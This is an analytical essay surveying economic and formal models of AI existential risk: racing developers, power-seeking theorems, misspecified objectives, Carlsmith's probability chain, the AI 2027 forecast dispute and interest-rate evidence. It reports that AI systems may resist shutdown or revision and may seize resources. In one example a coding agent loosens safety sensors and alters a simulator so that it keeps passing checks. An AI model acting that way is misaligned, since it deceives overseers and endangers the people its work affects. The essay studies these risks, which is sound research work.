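Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption means more to them. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 times a year's consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 times to someone who consumes twice the average. If AI brings 10 percent growth at a 2 percent yearly risk of extinction, the poorer person should accept the gamble and the richer one should refuse it. Yet the people who run AI companies are very rich, and they are going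 ahead. Growiec and Prettner suggest that political leaders and company heads may have exceptionally little fear of existential risk, or may feel that competition forces them to continue. Another possible reason is that they expect far more than an average share of the gains.

The calculation for the poor assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, which would not happen in Hanson's em economy. Suppose that AI multiplies consumption by 50 for a fifth of the population and leaves everyone else's consumption unchanged. A planner who adds up everyone's utility would still accept an extinction risk of about 11 percent with log utility, or 3 percent with γ = 2. The other four-fifths would face that risk for no benefit, so each of them would be right to refuse it.

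## Models that try to derive the danger

Growth models take the probability of extinction as an input. Other models derive part of the danger from competition between developers, from incomplete objectives, or from the usefulness of power. Several of these were between two and ten years old when Cowen said in May 2023 that no model existed.

### Racing and safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine n teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at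 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally safe rival. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. At equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

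$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac1n,\qquad\text{so}\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The table applies the paper's formulas to the case μ = 1.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = ½ | 5 teams, e = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

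In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. To the researchers' surprise, it also rises when capabilities are public, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study a promise by AI firms to share enormous profits, which would leave the losers of the race better off.

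The percentages are a poor guide to real-world risk, because μ doesn't correspond to any measured quantity. It is also unclear whom to count as a team. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries. With n = 72 and e = 1, the formula gives a risk of 99 percent, but few of those programmes had any real chance of winning.

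Armstrong and his colleagues also assume that less safety means more disasters, and that any team can remove the risk completely by choosing s = 1, so a careful developer without rivals would be perfectly safe. Yudkowsky would reject this, since he doubts that anyone knows how to make such a system safe. *To regulate or not* (2019) changes another assumption, so that a disaster hits only the reckless developer, which loses its gains. This fits a faulty product that ruins its maker, but not extinction, which would kill careful developers and everyone else too.

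### Firms that can slow down

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and can't react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a similar comparison that Carlsmith made in 2025 between the capability a developer can handle safely and the capability it has reached.

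Suppose both firms start level with safety, and let k be the growth rate of their profits if both race. If racing brings a constant yearly risk λ and the firms discount the future at a rate r, the two policies are worth

$$\text{racing: }\frac{1}{r-k+\lambda}\qquad\qquad\text{keeping pace with safety: }\frac{1}{r-gk}$$

for each unit of current profit. Both firms therefore do better by keeping pace with safety if

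$$\lambda>(1-g)\,k$$

If racing makes profits grow by 6 percent a year and safety advances at half of full speed, the firms' threshold is a risk of 3 percent a year. The public's limit would be much lower, because the firms count only their lost profits. By the rule in Jones's first growth model, people who value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption should accept a risk of only 0.5 percent a year for three extra points of growth.

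Even when both firms would gain from restraint, each may race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when risk is low, and that racing is no longer an equilibrium when risk is high. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety progress favours restraint, but a race is still possible even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI.

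Fudenberg and Koh's result on information is nearly the opposite of Armstrong's. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, each can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. The results differ because Armstrong's teams cannot respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that rivals can respond seems more realistic, since developing AI takes years and firms watch one another's releases. That supports openness about internal progress.

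*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three motives for racing: impatience, the contest for first place, and the fact that a firm bears only part of the risk it creates. This distinction helps a regulator because a remedy for one motive may not affect the others. But in all of these models, the link between going too fast and disaster is still an assumption.

### An AI with its own control problem

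The economist Gans (2017) reaches a more reassuring result in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. He starts from Bostrom's example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and places it in a "jungle economy", a model by Piccione and Rubinstein in which the strong take what the weak have.

Gaining strength uses up resources, so the AI keeps gaining it only while the next person's property is worth more than the resources needed to take it. Suppose that total resources are 1, that everyone owns an equal share, and that becoming stronger than a fraction y of humanity uses up ky². The AI ends up with y − ky², which is greatest at y = 1/(2k). If k is below ½, the AI takes everything. If k is 1, it takes only what the weaker half of humanity owns.

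Gans then assumes that the paperclip AI can't improve itself directly and can become stronger only by switching on another AI that specialises in gaining power. The specialist would have a different goal and would become stronger than the paperclip AI, so the paperclip AI would face the same control problem that people face. It would foresee that the specialist would take all the resources and leave none for paperclips, so it would not switch the specialist on. It could still use research AIs, which find better ways of making paperclips but can't seize anything. It would then have to get resources by trade, which leaves people no worse off.

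This argument depends on the specialist being a separate agent. Gans says the danger returns if a single system can improve itself and keep its original goal, and he recommends that researchers study whether this is possible. He also doubts that the paperclip AI could program the specialist to hand over the power it gains, because the specialist could never be sure its job was finished and would keep gathering more in case it needed it.

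The result also requires betrayal to be nearly certain. To extend Gans's model, suppose the paperclip AI holds a share x of the world's resources, and the specialist has a probability q of staying loyal and delivering all of them. An AI that maximises the average number of paperclips will switch the specialist on if q is greater than x. If it holds a thousandth of the world's resources, a 1 in 500 chance of loyalty is enough. Nothing in the model prevents people from building a power-seeking AI themselves, perhaps for an army.

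### Objectives that leave something out

The closest match to Cowen's request is a principal–agent model by two Berkeley computer scientists. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a person who can change the world only through a robot. The person cares about L features of the world but can include only some of them in the robot's objective. Resources are limited, so increasing one feature eventually means reducing another.

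Unlike the AI in Cowen's version, which wants a payment and may shirk, this robot has no wishes of its own and never shirks. The trouble comes from an incomplete instruction, as when a firm pays its staff for sales but neglects to tell them to be honest. Economists have long studied such incomplete contracts. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the paper as a formal statement of the alignment problem, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes several other approaches that borrow from the same economics.

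Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they leave out the last two because they are hard to measure. The squares of the four quantities can't add up to more than 100. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the quantities start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. As the system increases the two it measures, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero, which brings the total down to about 14, lower than at the start.

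They prove that this holds in general. If the robot's optimisation converges, every feature omitted from its objective ends at its lowest possible level, because as long as any of that feature is left, the robot can trade a little of it for more of a feature the objective includes.

How much harm this does depends on whether the features can replace one another. If an extra dollar of revenue always made up for a lost unit of well-being, people could lose all their well-being and be no worse off. The loss is unlimited only if gains in the listed features eventually stop making up for losses in the omitted ones, and if the omitted ones can fall far enough. Both conditions are plausible for things like breathable air. But the model doesn't show that designers would omit anything so vital, or that a robot would have the power to destroy it.

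It also suggests that the person revise the objective at regular intervals. The robot can then produce lasting benefits, even under pessimistic assumptions about how it behaves between revisions. In the example, the designers would revise it when the total reached 20. This works only while the robot accepts revisions. People who warn about AI argue that a capable system would have reasons to resist them, but the model doesn't include resistance or deception.

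### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how complete an objective has to be. They consider a very capable agent with a fixed objective that scores outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them. An untrained robot falls over and does little harm, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world. Marklund et al. set a threshold between these two outcomes and call any outcome below it catastrophic.

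They then prove a lower limit on I, the number of bits of information about the designer's wishes that a safe objective must contain:

$$I\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\;D\!\left(V\,\|\,\varepsilon\right)$$

Here V is the safety threshold on a scale where 1 is the best result, and ε is roughly what an arbitrary objective would achieve. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart V and ε are. p is the upper limit on the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. A small p makes the requirement so large because a designer who doesn't know which outcomes will be possible has to approve many alternatives.

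With V = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is not much. If p is one in a trillion, it needs about 500 gigabytes. Marklund and his colleagues think real cases are far worse, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the list might contain millions or billions of them. So the theorem makes a safe objective impractical only if p or ε is extremely small, and nobody has measured either.

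Its most doubtful assumption is that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. Someone who had learned that a blackout in Paris was bad would have no idea whether one in Lyon was bad too. The paper also considers groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argues that the requirement stays as large if similar outcomes are about equally attainable. But it leaves more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work, and those could greatly reduce the requirement.

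In one of their examples, a utility company tells a coding agent to reduce power cuts and to pass periodic safety simulations. Most cuts happen because sensors shut equipment down to protect it, so the agent loosens the sensors' limits and then alters the simulator to keep passing. The company can forbid both tricks once it knows about them, but it can't list every trick in advance. A less capable agent would be safer, and Marklund and his colleagues prove that with the right limit on capability, even a crude objective can do better than no AI. In the recommendation website example, moderate optimisation also helps, while unlimited optimisation does harm.

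### Why most goals favour staying switched on

The models of bad objectives leave open whether an AI would resist correction. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, addressed this question by turning instrumental convergence into a theorem. They used Markov decision processes, a standard framework that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state and the probability of each outcome. A reward function gives every state a score, and an optimal policy earns the highest score possible.

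Suppose an agent can either let someone shut it down or stay on and settle in one of three other states. If a set of scores makes shutdown the best result, swapping shutdown's score with that of any other state makes staying on best. The top score can go to any of the four states, and in three of those cases the agent should avoid shutdown. With a thousand other states, that rises to 1,000 cases out of 1,001. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open.

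Turner and his colleagues define an agent's power in a state as the best result it could achieve from there, averaged over many reward functions. If the reward for each final state is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent's power is ½ when it can reach only one final state and ¾ when it can reach three.

The theorem counts reward functions, but engineers don't choose them at random. They could choose one of the few that favour shutdown, although Turner and his colleagues think these may be hard to specify. The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain of its goal. Gans describes a model by Hadfield-Menell and others in which an AI leaves its off-switch alone because it shares the person's interests and the person may know something the AI doesn't.

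Even in this framework, the action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has an example in which one action leads to a power of ¾ and another to ⅔, but the first has only a ⅓ probability of being optimal.

The results also cover only perfect policies in a world with finitely many states, whereas training produces imperfect policies. The model has no people in it, and Turner and his colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower others. They have shown that most goals make it useful to keep options open, which is much weaker than the claim about permanent disempowerment that Thorstad disputes.

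### Multiplying the steps

None of these results gives the probability of a catastrophe. Carlsmith estimated one from inputs that all concern events before 2070. Most of these inputs are easy to state.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced planning systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
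| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly everyone, and that is an existential catastrophe | about 37%, implied by his total | about 5% |

Someone who is certain of the first premise but accepts the other figures gets about 8 percent. Carlsmith's high-end inputs give about 40 percent.

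The main objection to this method is that it makes the answer too low. Yudkowsky calls the error the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so each step they add pulls the product down. They may also judge later steps without fully assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that alignment is very hard and a 70 percent chance that it is easier. Each of four steps has a probability of 90 percent in the first case and 30 percent in the second, for an average of 48 percent. Multiplying the averages gives 5 percent, but the correct answer is 20 percent, because the first step happening makes the others more likely.

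Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible. He also treats his figure as a lower bound on the probability of the kind of catastrophe he studies, since it could happen even if a premise were false. For example, someone might build such a system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. But he points out that an argument with fewer steps may simply leave its conditions unstated, because some events do require many things to happen.

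The same bias can also make the danger look too high. If survival depends on six conditions and each is given a probability of 80 percent, the chance of survival is only 26 percent. Carlsmith tried a version about things going well and a version with three premises, which also came to about 5 percent. This agreement is weak evidence that the number of steps doesn't bias the estimate, because he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between versions.

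The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) tried to represent more of the argument than a single chain can. Its diagram uses boxes for disputed questions, such as how fast takeoff would be, and arrows to show which answers affect which others. Two routes to catastrophe can depend on the same box, which addresses the correlation problem directly. *A Model-Based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which members of the project published a few months after Cowen's interview, turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model that accepts ranges instead of single figures. This shows how uncertain the total is, but the ranges are still people's judgements.

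### Was there really no model?

By May 2023, Cowen's claim that "there isn't a single model" had several exceptions besides Carlsmith's product of probabilities: models of the race between developers, of an AI's incentive to gain power, and of an AI with an incomplete objective. The last had the principal–agent form Cowen had asked for. Gans, an economist, had written his paper more than five years earlier.

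All of these models make an argument's logic explicit, which is the first purpose of a model. For instance, they show that Gans's reassurance fails if an AI can improve itself without changing its goal, and that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result fails if every loss can be compensated for.

Few of these models yield a usable number. Only Carlsmith's product of probabilities and the MTAIR models estimate the probability of a real catastrophe, and both rely on judgements about each step. The percentages in *Racing to the Precipice* depend on a quantity nobody can measure. Fudenberg and Koh's model can show how much risk would make restraint worthwhile, but not how much risk there is. Turner's fractions are proportions of reward functions, and Marklund's bits measure how much a designer must specify.

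None of these models had made predictions about catastrophe and checked them against data. If Cowen meant a model tested in this way, his complaint was fair. The theorems describe mechanisms but not how likely they are to operate, and the probability models assign each step a number that isn't derived from a mechanism. Combining the two would require measuring how often training produces unintended goals and how often systems with such goals resist correction.

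## Whether the models met the standard of peer review and testing

Peer review checks a paper's reasoning, usually before publication, while testing checks its predictions against data. Cowen wanted both, and from 2023 onwards people who worried about AI tried to provide them in several ways.

### The forum's answer in 2023

The first responses came from forum readers. One offered $300 for an explicit model of how much more capable an AI becomes for each extra unit of resources it puts into improving itself. Another, commenting on *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, wanted to pay a respected economist to build models of AI risk, if the money could be found.

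Cowen was right not to count the small simulation of deception and oversight as evidence, because its result depends on how fast each improves, and nobody had measured either rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that oversight starts twice as strong as deception and improves by 10 percent a year, while deception improves by 20 percent. Deception then overtakes oversight after eight years, but it never does if the two rates are swapped.

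Joe Brenton, who created the prediction market on whether Cowen would acknowledge a model, thought the MTAIR project's interactive version of Carlsmith's argument might resolve the market to yes (*All of Joe Brenton's Comments + Replies*). Samuel Dylan Martin replied that the MTAIR model plausibly described, in Cowen's phrase, "how the world is supposed to end", because each step depends on the ones before it. He added that more detailed causal models could supply some of the inputs. But in June 2025 Cowen still wrote that the field needed formal modelling, which suggests that nothing from 2023 had satisfied him.

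### Getting a paper past referees

Growiec and Prettner posted their paper on the economics of p(doom) as a preprint on 10 March 2025. That November, Growiec wrote on a forum that journals had turned it down seven times without sending it to referees. One of them, the foresight journal *Futures*, replied that the topic was outside its scope.

Another journal did send the paper out for review, then rejected it. According to Growiec, one referee called the probabilities "highly subjective" and said they lacked empirical support. The same referee found the definitions of alignment and corrigibility (whether people can still correct an AI's goals) too abstract and lacking practical steps. Growiec also quotes an objection that the assumption that nobody could reverse an AI takeover was too absolute.

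Growiec answered that the probabilities are subjective by design, since measuring them would require past cases in which humanity lost control of an AI and died out. He added that the main argument doesn't depend on any particular figure, because even a very small chance of extinction usually justifies spending more on safety. But how small a chance is enough depends heavily on the value the model assigns to a year of life, and the paper's value is far higher than Jones's. None of the objections Growiec reports concerned this assumption, though checking it would have helped readers more than asking for data that can't exist.

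This is one author's account, written soon after a rejection that he admits left him frustrated, and he quotes only fragments of the reviews. The paper has since been published, as a 2026 article in *Economic Modelling* according to Growiec's list of publications. On 29 May 2026, nearly fifteen months after the preprint, Growiec and Prettner released the files needed to repeat its calculations.

Other work had passed peer review earlier. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, Boudry and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks, and Growiec's *Existential risk from transformative AI* all appeared in journals in 2024. One researcher who answered Growiec's complaint had published about ten peer-reviewed papers on transformative AI, after many rejections. Growiec still lists *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) as a working paper.

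Journals did publish work on the subject, but they may have favoured some approaches over others. In a later comment, Growiec said that reviewers hate unfamiliar set-ups and that small changes to established models are much easier to publish. Jones's paper fits that description, since it adds a risk of extinction to fairly standard growth theory. If Growiec is right, the published literature leans towards scenarios in which most of economics still applies, and the shortage of articles about stranger scenarios is little evidence of how likely they are.

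### The AI 2027 timeline model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project released the best-known attempt at a model, *AI 2027*, directly to the public. It is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, and whether it then kills everyone depends on what governments do. Scott Alexander wrote up the story, which came with five research appendices and some computer code. One appendix forecast when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The forecasters, chiefly Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, considered 2027 a plausible year, though their median estimates were later.

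The forecasters started from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR compares AI systems with people on software tasks. If an AI has an 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes, it succeeds at 80 percent of the tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. The horizon had been doubling regularly, so the forecasters asked when it would reach the level of a superhuman coder. Jurkovic put that level at a month and a half of human work, and Lifland put it at ten years of human work.

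They gave a probability of about 40 percent to ordinary exponential growth and about 40 percent to something faster. On the faster curve, the horizon starts at 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Their main argument for the faster curve was that longer tasks may need few new skills. Someone who can complete a week-long project has perhaps learned most of what a year-long project requires.

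In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist as well as a chess-playing blogger, published a long critique of this appendix. He began by working out what the faster curve implies. The time needed for n doublings is

$$t_n=4.5\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^{\,n-1})=45\,(1-0.9^{\,n})\ \text{months}$$

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes, so the predicted horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. The table applies the formula to four cases, counting a month and a half as 250 working hours and ten years as 20,000, and leaves out the model's other adjustments.

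| Horizon at the start | Horizon needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

On the faster curve, an AI that could only do tasks that take a human 15 nanoseconds would become a superhuman coder at most 16 months later than one that could do 15-minute tasks. When a Reddit user lowered the starting ability to 15 nanoseconds in the project's own code, the median forecast moved only to 2035, and the most likely date stayed in 2026.

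A formula that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years, as titotal acknowledged, but he thought there was hardly any evidence that this one was. METR's data had only eleven points. He fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both curves matched the data about equally well. One predicted an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other predicted a horizon of a few months.

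The model also assumed that AI would speed up AI research. It applied this assumption to every curve, so even the "exponential" one grew faster than exponentially. When titotal ran that part of the model backwards, it implied that research in early 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself had estimated the help from AI tools at 3 to 30 percent. For a second version of the forecast, the forecasters fitted a curve in the appendix to scores on a test of research engineering, but their code used dates they had chosen themselves. Project members had also shared a graph as the model's prediction, although the model had not produced it.

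### Cowen's vindication and Mowshowitz's answer

Cowen recommended the critique in Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles*. He wrote that he had been saying for years that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling", and he considered the episode a vindication.

The criticism of *AI 2027* does support the demand for formal modelling. The forecasters had written down a rule and published their code, so anyone could find the flaw in the faster curve, and a Reddit user did so by changing one number. If *AI 2027* had been only a story, critics could have called it far-fetched but could not have shown which assumption produced the forecast date.

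The case for traditional peer review is weaker, because titotal's critique was a blog post that no journal had reviewed. Mowshowitz made this point when he wrote, "This is the peer! This is the review!" He thought the critique was excellent, and agreed that the forecasters should have allowed for more uncertainty and that the nanosecond experiment had exposed a real fault. But he thought titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of physics. He argued that people have to make decisions about AI and so need the best estimate available, and he thought nobody had offered a better one. He also argued that doublings get easier, at least for long tasks, because an AI that can keep a project going for a year and recover from its own mistakes can already do most of what a two-year project requires.

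Mowshowitz's account of how the review came about is less reassuring than he makes it sound. titotal had meant to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, but changed his mind only when it kept spreading, including through a video with millions of views. Almost a million people had visited the website within weeks. People do this kind of review after a model has become famous and persuaded others, so obscure models may never get it. The project had consulted hundreds of people before publication, but some of them saw only parts of the text.

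Lifland and Kokotajlo replied to titotal and paid him $500 for finding mistakes. They admitted that the graph was wrong, dropped one argument for the faster curve because it supported the opposite conclusion, and conceded that their choice of formula was "fairly arbitrary". They still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility, with a probability of roughly 25 to 40 percent in their updated model. They said the probability would stay above 10 percent even for someone who rejected the idea that doublings get easier. Cowen called the reply a "not very good non-response", which is unfair because it conceded several errors, but it did give him little new evidence for the curve. One forum reader concluded that the forecasters had chosen so many numbers by intuition that they might as well have drawn the graph by hand.

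### Revisions and grades

The criticism changed the forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland's median date for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can) was 2031 in April 2025. He moved it to 2033 in July, partly because of corrections to the model, and to 2035 in November, after early results from a new model. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026. The AI Futures Project released the new model on 31 December 2025.

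In February 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compared the scenario with events. Progress on the measures the group could quantify had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The predicted best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was 85 percent by mid-2025, and the actual best was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

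METR's time horizon rose at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the 2025 model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph that members had shared. A reader who relied on the graph would have thought the forecast was failing, even though the model behind it was on track.

That success is almost no evidence for or against the disputed curve. Again without the other adjustments, a horizon that starts at 15 minutes reaches 60 minutes after nine months of steady doubling and 65 minutes on the faster curve. After two years the figures are 10 hours and 38 hours, so measurements from 2027 could distinguish the two curves. However, the AI Futures Project warns that horizons get harder to measure as systems become more capable.

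The group also graded itself, and some grades depended on its later judgements. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that a very low score for how much AI was speeding up AI research came mostly from a lower estimate of how much AI had already been helping in early 2025, and much less from slow progress since. By the time of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's timelines had shortened slightly again, and it considered its evidence noticeably better.

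### Could journals have done it?

Journals would have struggled to keep up with the models. While the paper on p(doom) was awaiting publication, the AI Futures Project released its original timeline model, an update in June 2025 and a replacement in December. A referee who took six months to review the original would have reported on a model that its makers had already abandoned. The reviews Growiec describes also suggest that some referees would have objected to any forecast based on judgement.

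But an editor, unlike a blogger, can hold a paper back until its authors fix it. A competent referee would probably have asked how the result changed when the 10 percent figure changed, and the forecasters would have had to answer before a million people saw the scenario. Instead, they decided which corrections to make and when, and titotal complained that an early graph with a known error was still on the website. They could have had much of the benefit of peer review without a journal by paying a few sceptics to run the code before the launch, rather than paying titotal afterwards, when they gave him $500, a small sum for what he found.

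In this case, open criticism of the scenario was faster and more detailed than the reviews Growiec reports. The scenario could be tested only against later events, which worked because its predictions were dated and numerical. But those predictions concern how quickly AI improves and how much money it earns. The forecast could be exactly right about when superhuman coders arrive without showing whether people would lose control of them, and loss of control was the process Cowen had asked to see in a model.

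## What interest rates, share prices and bets reveal

The AI Futures Project could grade its forecasts only after the dates had passed. Prices offer an earlier check, because anyone who lends money for thirty years acts on some expectation about those years, however vague. In January 2023, when long-term real interest rates were low, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that the prospect of transformative AI should raise those rates, whether people expect the technology to make them rich or to kill them.

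### Why riches and extinction both raise interest rates

People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save, because extra money will matter less to them then. People who expect to die before a loan is repaid have little reason to lend. In both cases more people want to borrow and fewer want to lend, so the interest rate rises until the amounts people want to borrow and lend are equal.

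The size of the effect follows from one comparison. Someone who lends a unit of consumption for a year gives up its value today, u′(c₀). A year later she gets back 1 + r units, each worth u′(c₁) to her. She gives them less weight because she is impatient (at a rate ρ) and because there is a probability δ that humanity has died out. She is indifferent about making the loan if

$$u'(c_0)=(1-\rho)(1-\delta)(1+r)\,u'(c_1)$$

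If consumption grows at a rate g, an extra unit is worth about γg less to her next year than it is now. Here γ is the same number that measured risk aversion in the growth models. For small rates, the condition becomes

$$r\approx\rho+\delta+\gamma g$$

Economists call this equation the Ramsey rule when it leaves out the extinction hazard. With impatience of 1 percent, γ = 1 and growth of 2 percent, the real interest rate is 3 percent. Adding an extinction hazard of 5 percent a year raises it to 8 percent. With no hazard but growth of 30 percent, which Chow and colleagues assume for aligned transformative AI, the rate is 31 percent.

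Nobody is certain about any of this, and uncertainty weakens the effect of growth. Suppose lenders see an even chance that growth will be 2 percent or 30 percent for the next ten years. With γ = 1, they would pay the following price for a promise of one unit of consumption in ten years' time:

$$P=e^{-0.1}\left(\tfrac12e^{-0.2}+\tfrac12e^{-3}\right)\approx0.39$$

This corresponds to an interest rate of 9.3 percent a year, well below 17 percent, the average of 3 and 31. The bond is worth most in the future where people stay relatively poor, so that future counts for more in the price.

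### What the model predicted for 2023

To get a figure for the whole market, Chow and colleagues took yearly probabilities from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy whose forecasts many people in the field used. In their smoothed version, the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives is 2 percent until 2030, 3 percent until 2036 and 4 percent after that. They assumed a 15 percent chance that it would be misaligned and kill everyone, and growth of 30 percent otherwise. The model then gives a 30-year real rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent if nobody expects transformative AI.

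The actual 30-year rate in the United States was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 and had averaged 0.7 percent over the year. In autumn 2021, the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a rate of minus 2.4 percent. The simple model overstates rates even without AI, so Chow and his co-authors stress the difference AI makes.

| Belief about transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
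|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% chance by 2043 (Cotra) | about 3 points |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 points |

Real rates in their data had never exceeded 5 percent. They concluded that markets decisively rejected transformative AI arriving within ten years and did not consider it especially likely within 30 to 50 years.

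The first conclusion is much stronger than the second. Long-term real rates rose by about two percentage points during 2022, which Chow and his co-authors attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. If events like these can move rates that far, nobody could detect the half point that a 10 percent chance by 2043 would add.

Low rates also count against some estimates of doom far more than others. Carlsmith's estimate of 10 percent by 2070 is a risk of about 0.2 percent a year, which would raise interest rates by 0.2 percentage points. Hendrycks's estimate of 80 percent would raise them by 8 points if the risk were spread evenly over 20 years. Bond prices are therefore good evidence that investors did not share Hendrycks's fears on that timescale, but almost no evidence about whether they agreed with Carlsmith.

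### Growth, mortality and saving

Cowen's "Third Law" is that all propositions about real interest rates are wrong. Chow and his co-authors blame much of the confusion on measurement. Most bonds pay a fixed sum of money, so to find the real rate, economists have to subtract expected inflation, which they estimate poorly. Inflation-linked bonds avoid the problem because their payments rise with prices, but they are fairly new. In data for the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher rates on these bonds have tended to be followed by faster growth over the next ten years, and the American and British data show the same pattern over longer periods.

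In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the academic version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) added forecasts from a survey of professional economists that covers 89 countries. They found that where expected growth was one percentage point higher, the real rate on inflation-linked bonds was about 0.6 points higher. Comparing changes over time gave an average of about 0.5 points. If a relationship of this size held for very fast growth, a jump from 2 to 30 percent would raise rates by about 15 points, instead of the 28 that the equation gives with γ = 1.

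Such a jump is far outside the range of the data, though. Expected growth also explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes. Earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates or cruder measures of inflation, had found a weak or even negative relationship.

There is no comparable record for extinction because nobody has measured how that risk has changed, so Chow and colleagues rely on how individuals behave when they learn how long they are likely to live. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In another study there, villagers invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about life expectancy. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely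 to finish college.

These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but none of them measures an interest rate. Education is also an unusual investment, because people can't leave it to their children as they can savings. Extinction would kill the children too, so expecting it might affect saving more than these cases suggest.

### Long timelines or a market mistake

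Chow and colleagues offer two readings of the low rates. If markets use information well, transformative AI is probably decades away, and people who expect it sooner should change their minds. If markets are wrong, rates will rise when investors notice, and anyone who bets on the rise beforehand can make a lot of money. They prefer the first reading as a starting point, but present it as one piece of evidence to combine with others.

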